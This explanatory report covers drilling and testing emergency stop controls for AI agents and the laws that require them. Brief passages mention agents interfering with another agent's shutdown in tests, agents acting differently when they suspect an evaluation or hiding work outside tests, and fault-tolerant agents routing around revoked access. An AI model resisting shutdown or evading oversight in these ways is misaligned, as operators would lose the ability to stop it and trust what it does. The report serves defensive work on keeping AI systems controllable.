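The observers also have to watch for long enough. Half an hour is enough to check a queue that empties every five minutes, but it could miss a job that runs at eight each morning, so they also need a list of the agent's schedules. In *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), Lu, a researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a harder case in which a program starts a new task when the agent's regular signal stops. Stopping the agent would trigger the task, so the stop routine has to disable that program first. Lu also recommends keeping the observers' criteria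 and records where neither the agent nor the stop routine can change them.

### A drill on an invoice-paying agent

In this invented example, a company's agent handles suppliers' invoices. It pays urgent ones directly through the bank and puts ordinary ones in a queue, which a payment program sends to the bank every five minutes. It hands invoices with unclear details to a helper agent, which adds the ones it approves to the same queue.

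For the drill, the accounts team prepares 40 invoices for $1 each from a made-up supplier whose bank account belongs to the company. The organisers run it on the live system after the day's real payments have gone out. The engineer on call knows the drill will happen that week but not when. The team predicts that the agent will take its last action within 40 seconds of the order to stop, and allows two minutes at most.

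| Time | Since the order | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00:00 | | The organisers start the agent on the 40 invoices |
| 16:06:00 | | The engineer receives an alert that the agent is paying an unapproved supplier |
| 16:11:20 | 0:00 | She sets `agent_may_run` to false |
| 16:11:45 | 0:25 | The stop routine cancels nine payments in the queue |
| 16:11:50 | 0:30 | The routine ends the main agent's process, which is waiting for the bank to confirm a payment. The dashboard shows "stopped" |
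| 16:11:52 | 0:32 | The bank accepts that payment |
| 16:13:05 | 1:45 | The helper agent adds an invoice to the empty queue, followed by three more |
| 16:15:00 | 3:40 | The payment program sends those four payments to the bank |
| 16:16:20 | 5:00 | The helper adds a fifth invoice to the queue |
| 16:16:30 | 5:10 | The engineer checks the bank's records and finds the four payments |
| 16:17:00 | 5:40 | She revokes the helper's credentials and the payment program's bank key |
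| 16:17:25 | 6:05 | The queue refuses the helper's sixth invoice, and she ends the helper's process |
| 16:47:25 | 36:05 | The observers have seen no activity for half an hour and end their watch |

The agent had paid 12 invoices before the order, and five more payments went out after it. The time to stop was five minutes, measured to the last action that succeeded, which was the helper's fifth queue entry. Anyone relying on the dashboard would have recorded a pass after 30 seconds. The engineer had taken 5 minutes and 20 seconds to decide before the order, and the team records that time separately because a faster flag would not shorten it.

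The first fault was that the list of programs the stop routine ends was incomplete. An upgrade two months earlier had started to run helpers under a separate account, and nobody had added it to the list. The software now registers each helper when it starts. The queue also rejects new entries while `agent_may_run` is false, as a safeguard in case the list becomes incomplete again.

The team found the second fault when it prepared to restart the agent. The bank's records showed 17 payments and the agent's showed 16. The bank had accepted the missing payment two seconds after the stop routine ended the agent's process. The observers left the mismatch uncorrected and restarted the agent with only the invoice for that payment, to see whether it would check with the bank before paying. It paid the invoice a second time, so with a real supplier the drill would have caused a double payment.

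### Restarting without repeating work

When an agent stops halfway through an action, its own records may not show whether the action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this problem by crashing and interrupting an agent's software at chosen points. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, using ten kinds of fault. A separate record kept at the receiving system showed which actions had taken place.

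In 200 comparisons involving a crash or a repeated request, each of three simpler designs repeated the action 117 times. Xu's full design never did, because it gave every action a permanent identifier and the receiving system refused any identifier it had already received. When Xu kept the identifiers but removed the step that checks with the receiving system after a crash, the agent could not determine whether the action had gone through in any of the 100 comparisons. The invoice agent needs both an identifier that the bank checks and a step that queries the bank about any payment that got no response.

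With these safeguards, the full design completed actions at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. When Xu made its record storage fail, the design left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it did not mark an action as finished without proof. A protection with less overhead also worked in some cases. If the receiving system accepted a change only from a certain starting state, the second request failed because the first had already changed that state. A payment service could do the same by paying only invoices marked "approved" and immediately marking each one "paid".

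The study is an unreviewed preprint. Its trials reused 24 cases and involved alerts and support tickets, not bank payments, so the results are less general than the large number of trials suggests. However, the mechanism behind the double payment is simple enough that it probably occurs elsewhere.

Before returning the agent to real work, the team also has to check what it left behind. Lu recommends reviewing saved instructions and shared memory, which could restart the old work. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. Operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In the invoice example, this means turning the flag off and on once more after the repairs.

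Test accounts need to be removed completely after a drill. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current session, from removing its identity and all its access. A team that only revokes the drill's accounts leaves them registered, and other systems may still trust them. Knight Capital's disaster-recovery test in 2011 became expensive because one desk kept using the test data afterwards.

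### What published proposals would test

Some drills recommended for AI agents do not test the stop control. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* advises staff to walk through their emergency instructions every quarter and carry them out in full, outside the live system, twice a year. Those instructions cover how people do the agents' work by hand when the agents are unavailable, so a company could pass every such drill without having a kill switch.

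These exercises still make it easier for an engineer to order a stop, because the engineer knows that colleagues can pay invoices by hand. AWS also recommends clear triggers for switching to manual work, such as an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. That trigger would miss an agent that pays the wrong supplier without producing errors, so a stop order needs its own triggers.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends deliberately causing faults at least once a month outside the live system and holding a game day every quarter. Teams write down beforehand which substitute should take over and how long recovery should take. They could add a stop command to the same schedule, but the drills described test how well agents keep working when something fails.

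Two other proposals do test a stop. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to systems and stopped all activity. The article recommends running the drill on agents working as a team, before they get any access. OpenAI's agents shared information and tools in July 2026, so testing them one at a time would have missed much of what they could do. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that researchers have also seen agents interfere with another agent's shutdown in controlled tests.

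It is better to test whether an agent has lost access than whether it will obey, because a company can confirm lost access at the bank or the mail server. The article sometimes describes the aim as obedience.

Tsipursky's commentary for network operators, *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives the most detailed instructions. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a supplier notice and an account update that are still queued. The operator withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

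| Proposal | What people do | What they learn | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, emergency instructions | Do the agents' work by hand | Whether the business can manage without agents | Walk-through every quarter, full drill twice a year |
| AWS, fault experiments | Break something the agents need | Whether substitutes take over and the system recovers | Monthly, with a game day every quarter |
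| Stand-down drill | Tell a team of agents to stop | Whether all of them have lost access and become inactive | Before they get access |
| Tsipursky | Withdraw permission in the middle of a task | Whether queued and delegated work stops too | Before they get permissions on the live system |

Tsipursky's test comes closest to a full shutdown drill, and it would have caught the helper agent in the invoice example. It does not include a restart, so it would have missed the double payment. Neither that test nor the stand-down drill has a fixed repeat interval, and a pass before launch is weak evidence that the switch still works a year later.

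### How many companies have tested a stop

The available figures come from companies that sell security or AI products, so they have an interest in showing a gap. Kiteworks, a data security company, asked 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The roughly 96 respondents who said they had one may have meant different things by "tested", which could cover both flipping a flag once and running a drill with queued work.

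ITPro reports that Kiteworks had forecast 60% and describes the gap as widening, but the two numbers are a poor basis for a trend. Wondrasek writes in *The 35% Problem* that the earlier figure came from 225 security leaders and concerned basic controls for containing a misbehaving agent. Asking different people a different question could produce the same rise without any company getting worse.

Wondrasek also cites a survey by Writer, an AI company, in which 35% of organisations said they could not shut down a rogue agent, but calls its method unverified. If both surveys are roughly right, many companies believe their shutdown controls work but have never tested them. A survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, shows similar overconfidence. Nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes, according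 to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. Operators need that measurement to tell whether the impact has ended.

### Fault injection on language-model agents

Researchers have only recently begun to apply chaos engineering to agents. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) describes a doctoral project to simulate faults such as failing agents and slow communication. At that stage, Owotogbe had reviewed the literature but had no experimental results on agents, and expected to finish by December 2028.

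Other researchers have since published test systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) places a fault injector between an agent and its tools, so that some calls return an error or an altered answer. Each agent attempts 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping twice at each setting, so its result at one setting is based on 40 runs. AgentChaos, by Tan, Sun and colleagues, instead alters the replies an agent receives from its language model, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026).

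*AgentCheck* (2026) reports scores for five agent configurations on 12 kinds of fault, with ten tests of each kind. Total scores ranged from 77 to 105 out of 120. The agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of ten tests when tools failed openly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when a tool returned bad data.

These systems measure how well an agent handles faults, an ability that can work against stopping. A call that fails because an operator has revoked the agent's access may look to the model like any other broken tool. An agent that is good at working around broken tools will try another route, as Liu and colleagues' agent was free to do. So a high score on fault tolerance is a reason to test the stop more carefully.

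Liu and colleagues, Xu and Khan all looked at whether actions took effect after an interruption, so their studies are more useful to a drill's organisers. The researchers used test systems they built or set up themselves. Their results show that a stop can fail in these ways, but not how often it does in companies, and none of them timed a person on call.

### What a run of clean drills proves

If a stop fails with probability p each time, the chance that n drills in a row all succeed is

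(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean drills in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A year of clean monthly drills rules out only failure rates above about 22%, at 95% confidence. A switch that fails one time in five would still pass all 12 drills about 7% of the time. Ruling out failure rates above 5% takes 59 clean drills, or nearly five years of monthly ones. If one of the 12 drills fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 34%, and if the company then repairs the switch, it has to start the count again because the earlier drills tested the switch before the repair.

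Running the same drill 59 times in a week would not solve this problem, because the formula assumes that each drill is a fresh, random test of the same switch. Many software faults appear every time under one set of conditions and never under another. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through one framework, pausing each for a person's approval. An action scheduled in the same step as the pause went ahead every time, while actions in later steps never did. Liu and colleagues got the same count in all 60 repetitions of their main experiment. Repeating a drill helps find faults that depend on timing, but the team learns more about other faults by changing the type of tool, the number of helpers or the state of the queue.

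If conditions stay the same, the next stop has a one in 13 chance, or about 8%, of taking longer than the slowest of 12 earlier stops. The company should therefore not promise that the slowest time in a year of drills is the longest a stop can take.

### Automatic checks every day, people every quarter

A program can set a test agent's flag to false every night and confirm that the agent stops. It can also check that a revoked key no longer works, that the list of helpers is complete and that the flag's setting reaches every server. This automated test takes almost no effort to repeat and finds a broken connection within a day. But, like Cloudflare's automated checks on its emergency logins, it cannot show whether the engineer on call will know what to do.

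Human drills can show that, but they take up people's time. The earlier illustrative rate of 0.2 hidden failures a year suggests how to combine the two. Suppose a daily check reveals 60% of the failure rate and a full drill every quarter reveals the rest. The switch is then dead about

0.12 × (1/365) / 2 + 0.08 × 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.010

of the time, compared with 0.008 for a full drill every month. The company gets almost the same protection from four human drills a year as from 12. As with HSE's shut-off valve, making the partial check hourly would hardly reduce the remaining risk.

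If a company applied AWS's suggested frequency of two full drills a year to the stop control, the figure would be about 0.02. That may be enough for an agent that rarely changes, provided the team also runs a full drill after any large change.

### Objections to drills

**Drills interrupt real work.** IT Brew reports that Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells controls for agents, compares stopping a whole system over one agent to closing an assembly plant over one faulty machine. That is an argument for narrower switches, and drills can be narrow too. The team can stop one agent or one type of agent at a quiet hour, with test work in its queue. If a service has to keep running, Lu advises having a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. A narrow stop is harder when records of who started what are incomplete, because the operator may have to stop unrelated work too.

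Drills also take staff time. Suppose five people spend three hours on each quarterly drill at $100 an hour, which comes to $6,000 a year. Suppose also that the company needs an emergency stop once every two years. At the same failure rate as before, quarterly full drills would cut the average chance that the switch doesn't work from 37% over five untested years to 2.5%. The drills would pay for themselves if a failed stop added more than about $35,000 to the damage. An agent that can only draft emails may never cause that much damage, but one that pays invoices could do so within minutes. This estimate leaves out the harm that a badly run drill can do.

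**A drill on a copy of the system misses faults that exist only in the live one.** AWS recommends practising outside the live environment, which avoids interrupting customers. But a test copy with a single gateway could not have reproduced the failure in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where only some gateways received the order. The invoice drill avoids this problem by running harmless work on the live system, but a hospital or a power network may have no quiet hour and no harmless equivalent of a $1 payment. A company in that position can rehearse the complete stop on a copy and test only single parts on the live system, such as revoking one test agent's key. It should then record which parts of the live switch remain untested.

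**People learn the drill.** If the same engineer receives the same alert on the first Monday of each month, she soon knows which button to press, and her times improve without making the company any safer. Organisers can choose the day at random, change the scenario and give the drill to whoever is on call. They can also include alerts where stopping the agent is the wrong answer, so that people have to decide. Even then, staff may guess that it is a drill, and Allspaw doubts that a planned exercise can reproduce the strain of a real failure. The decision time in a drill is therefore best treated as the shortest to expect in an emergency. Drills give stronger evidence about the switch itself, because the software works the same way whether or not the engineer suspects a test.

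Lu warns that a capable agent may notice an evaluation and change its behaviour. A made-up supplier with 40 invoices for $1 would be fairly easy to spot. This matters less if the stop works by cutting off the agent's keys and network, since the bank refuses a revoked key whatever the agent believes. The bigger concern is that the agent may act differently before the stop. If it starts extra programs only during real work, the drill can pass without testing whether the stop shuts those programs down.

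An agent may behave differently if it suspects a drill, and the organisers can partly avoid this by leaving the model out. Khan used ordinary scripts in place of language models because the stop control belongs to the software around the model. A script can start helpers, schedule jobs and ignore every polite request to stop, and it cannot suspect that it is being tested. The company can use the script as the hardest test of its switch and run other drills with the real agent to find out what the agent normally leaves running. Neither kind of drill would reveal an agent that hides work only outside tests, so the observers also need to compare the programs running on an ordinary day with the stop routine's list.

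## Laws and rules that require a stop function, and what they say about testing it

The law that comes closest to requiring shutdown drills covers automated trading, not AI agents. Since January 2018, firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union have had to keep a kill switch, test it every year and report the results to their senior managers. The EU's AI Act and the leading US bill also provide for a stop control, but neither would make a company test it at regular intervals. If a rule doesn't require a company to test its stop control and show someone else the results, a control that exists only on paper can satisfy the rule for years.

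### Europe's kill function for trading firms

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges they use. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one source of trouble without stopping the others.

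Cancelling a program's open orders doesn't stop it from sending new ones, so the regulation also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system without disrupting the market. The firm needs a policy on using the kill function, training for its staff, and a plan for managing the orders and positions that remain.

Several articles require tests that bear on the stop:

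| When | What the firm must test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before launching or substantially updating an algorithm | That people can switch it off if necessary when markets are under stress | In a separate test environment |
| Every year | That the kill function and other controls can withstand heavy trading | Without affecting live trading |
| Every year | Its plans for disruption, including the shutdown arrangements | The firm must revise the plans in light of the review |
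| Periodically | That staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency | Including outside trading hours |

In the yearly test under heavy trading, the firm has to run at twice its highest message count and twice its highest trading volume from the previous six months. Few drills for AI agents include anything similar, although it would be easy to add. If an invoice-paying agent's queue has never held more than 30 payments, the team would put 60 in it before giving the order to stop, because a routine that cancels nine payments without trouble may run out of time on 60.

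The regulation has two weaknesses as a model for testing. The yearly test under heavy trading must not touch live trading, so it can miss faults that exist only in the live system. A failure could also stay hidden for up to a year between tests, though the regulation reduces this risk by requiring further tests after substantial changes.

It also requires the trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. Knight Capital's router had no such limit in 2012.

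A firm's risk managers record the yearly assessment in a validation report. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. Senior managers then approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies found. The regulation does not require the firm to publish the report, but supervisors can ask to see it, and in Britain they have.

### What British supervisors found

Britain kept the regulation after it left the EU. The country's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined ten firms that trade with their own money for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA read their latest self-assessments and validation reports, then requested more data and met some of the firms.

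Self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018, and all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But some firms had out-of-date policies, and some had skipped parts of the regulation, such as the rules on outsourced technology. Some had not recorded who was responsible for the controls. Others tested their algorithms without a formal procedure or kept poor records of the tests.

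The FCA praised some practices that would suit a company that runs AI agents. Several firms first send small pilot trades to the live market and watch them closely, much as the team in the invoice drill used $1 payments. Some firms also look for material changes that staff wrongly classed as minor. A company that schedules drills by the number and kind of changes needs a check like this, because otherwise an engineer can avoid a drill by calling a change small.

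The FCA gave each firm private feedback. It also used attestations, in which a firm formally confirms that it is making the required progress. Two firms had to give one, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

The published review contains no finding about kill functionality. It says that ten firms had controls on incoming orders, but not how many could cancel every order at once or how long that would take. The officials worked mainly from documents, data and meetings, and the review describes no test in which they watched a firm use its switch. The review is useful evidence that a yearly duty keeps firms looking at their controls and that supervision finds neglected ones, but it provides little evidence that the switches work.

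### A yearly signature in the United States

The US market access rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It requires automatic limits on those orders but does not specifically require a kill switch. The limits can stop a program that tries to trade too much, but not one that causes trouble while staying below them.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires a broker to review its market access business at least once a year to make sure its controls are effective. The broker must follow a written procedure and document the review. Each year, the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker keeps these documents with its official records, where examiners can read them.

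The market access rule mainly requires a review, which does not necessarily include a test. Knight's own review, before the rule took effect, overlooked the risk in its order router. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, asks firms whether they test their controls and how they use the test for the chief executive's certification. This suggests that supervisors expect firms to do more than read the documents.

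The certification makes one senior person answerable for the controls. That gives a chief executive who has to sign it a reason to ask for proof, and the certification is only as reliable as the proof behind it.

Complying with such a regime costs each broker roughly $92,000 a year, based on SEC estimates. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports that the SEC expects about 500 brokers to spend an average of 160 hours a year each on compliance, at about $448 an hour, plus $20,500 on outside hardware and software. Most of that money pays for work other than testing a stop. In the earlier example, four drills a year on an AI agent cost $6,000 in staff time, so adding such drills to a rule of this kind would raise its cost by about 7%.

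### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The "safe state" requirement would seem to rule out a stop that causes an agent to repeat a payment when it restarts.

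The Act defines high-risk systems mainly by what they are used for. An agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan would usually count as high-risk, while one that pays suppliers' invoices probably would not. Many companies could therefore give an agent access to their bank accounts without being subject to Article 14.

Suppliers must test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, to make sure it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. These include the stop procedure in Article 14, so suppliers must test that procedure at least once. They must keep signed and dated test reports in their technical records, and regulators can request them. Companies that use the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

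The Act sets no interval for retesting the stop. A substantial modification can require a new assessment, but many of the ordinary changes that make a stop flag outdated may not count as substantial. Suppliers also have a general duty under the Act to monitor systems after sale, which might lead them to look for outdated stop flags.

These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to most high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

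### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would require certain companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and update them every year.

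The bill would also let the department order a company to act after a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage that nobody intended. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company that broke the law could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders.

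The bill does not require companies to test the switch. A company whose switch had failed unnoticed would arguably be breaking the law, because it would no longer be maintaining the capability, but it would have no obligation to check. The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This sensibly protects a company that finds a fault during a drill, but the 30 days do not begin for a company that never looks for faults.

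An official check would come only after an order. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would then verify this through an audit, technical records or an inspection. The government might therefore first learn whether a switch works during the emergency it was built for. The department would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, and it could recommend drills in them. It might try to require tests in its binding rules, though a company could argue that the bill doesn't give the department that power.

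The definition of a covered incident leaves a similar gap. It includes sabotage by an AI system, but not a stop that fails because someone forgot to add a new tool to the stop routine, unless the failure leads to one of the other listed events. A company could discover that its switch had not worked for a year, repair it, and never have to tell anyone. Any information it did submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws unless it was already public.

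The bill would cover few companies. The computing power used to develop the AI system would have to cost more than $100 million at market prices, and the company would have to earn at least $500 million a year from offering the system to others. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer at Reed Smith argues that these thresholds should reassure companies that only use AI. The bill would therefore not cover the stop flags those companies keep for their own agents. According to TechTarget, some customers are adding terms similar to a kill switch to their contracts with AI suppliers. A contract could go further than the bill and require the supplier to take part in a yearly drill.

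The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that its sponsors cite, because a covered incident has to occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents inside another company's servers have arguably left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to settle the question.

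Excluding tests does give companies less reason to avoid hard drills, because they would not have to report a covered incident if an agent interfered with a shutdown during one. A narrower exclusion could keep this benefit by applying only while a test's effects remain inside the test environment.

On November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended in early January 2027. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

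### Other proposals in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act is aimed at the companies that run agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on September 9 but had not formally introduced it a week later. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether their uses are acceptable. An organisation has to track its agents before it can stop them all, but WLRN's summary mentions no duty to have a stop control or to test one.

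The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require audits of AI developers and let the government license independent organisations to assess how those developers respond to risks. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". It is the only one of the three bills that would give outsiders a regular opportunity to ask for proof that a stop function works, though the assessors would decide whether to ask.

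As introduced, the bill would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits. That could rule out a state law requiring independent checks of a kill switch. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 Trahan proposed instead to keep state laws that give more protection, but she had not yet published the revised bill.

The US government has apparently restricted access to AI models without any of these laws. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act said the Commerce Department had used export controls to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their cyber capabilities. Export controls govern who may receive a technology. They don't require the supplier to keep a tested way of stopping a model, and they are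 poorly suited to incidents involving users who are already allowed to have the model.

### The dispute over mandatory switches

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes much of the case against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He accepts that companies sometimes need to shut down their own systems but thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to resolve a cyber intrusion immediately.

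He is probably right about fast incidents. Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary of homeland security would have to establish that a covered incident had occurred and consult two other senior officials, and a company would have up to 15 days to report the incident. That process would have been far too slow for OpenAI's agents in July. But the duty to keep a working switch would still help, because the company could use the switch without waiting for the government's order.

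Reason's article also describes concern that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The dates give some reason to doubt this, because the version on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The incident gave the sponsors a reason to press for a bill they had already written.

Thierer's more serious warning is about a "false baseline of safety". He expects companies to do only what the rule requires, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. The FCA's review is a limited test of this idea. It covered only ten firms in another industry, but they had been under detailed rules for more than seven years. Some neglected parts of the rules. Others went well beyond them, running many more tests than an exchange required or having outside auditors examine their self-assessments.

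The warning applies more strongly to a rule that requires a switch but no test. Managers, customers and regulators may assume that a legally required switch works, and that assumption makes an untested switch more dangerous than one everyone knows might fail. Dropping the requirement would remove the false assurance but also the switch. It would be better to require evidence, such as the date of the last full drill, how long the stop took and which parts of the system the drill left out.

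TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that shutting down a widely used model would also interrupt the companies that depend on it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill provides for milder steps first, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. These provisions address the problem well if the milder steps work, but moving thousands of customers to a backup model is itself an emergency procedure, and the bill does not require anyone to rehearse it. The trading rules are better on this point because firms must test their disruption plans every year.

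A mistaken order could be expensive. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have another five days to reply, so the order could stay in force for up to seven days before the company got an answer. At the bill's minimum revenue of $500 million a year, a full shutdown for that long would cost about $9.6 million in sales, while defying the order could bring fines of $140 million. For a company earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from one system, each day of a full shutdown would cost more than the maximum daily fine, but the attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the order.

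Thierer also fears that officials would misuse the power. The requirement for a proportionate response, the right to appeal to a federal court and the mandatory report to Congress would limit misuse, but mostly after the order had taken effect. A law could avoid this risk by requiring companies to keep and test a switch without giving officials control over its use, as the European trading regulation does.

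Some AI systems can't be stopped from a single point. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can cut off every agent that depends on the model, but once people have downloaded a model, each copy needs its own stop. Even a company's internal copies can be hard to find, as OpenAI learned in July. The bill would not create a central switch. According to Anadolu, the government would have no direct access to developers' servers, and each company would carry out the order itself. When deciding which models to cover, the department would also have to consider how developers release them. In an August interview published by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu based the urgency of the bill on "advanced closed-weight models", the kind that developers keep on their own servers. Requiring a switch is reasonable for those models, but for downloadable models, the companies running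 the agents would need to keep and test their own stop controls.

The table compares the rules and proposals as of December 2026, using the latest reported status for the bills.

| Rule or proposal | Must a stop exist? | Must anyone test it? | Who sees the result? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2017/589 on automated trading | Yes | Yes, every year and after substantial changes | Senior managers and any internal auditors; supervisors on request | In force since January 2018; Britain has its own version |
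| US market access rule | Automatic limits on orders, but no kill switch by name | A yearly review, which need not be a live test | The chief executive certifies compliance; examiners can read the records | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Before sale or first use, with no fixed interval afterwards | Regulators on request | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
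| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, for a few large companies | No; the government checks compliance after an emergency order | Homeland Security, after an order | In a House committee on November 26 |
| FRONTIER Act | No such duty reported | Audits of developers, with no stop test reported | Independent assessors could ask | Introduced in July; revision under discussion in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No such duty reported | No such duty reported | No such duty reported | Announced on September 9; not introduced by September 16 |
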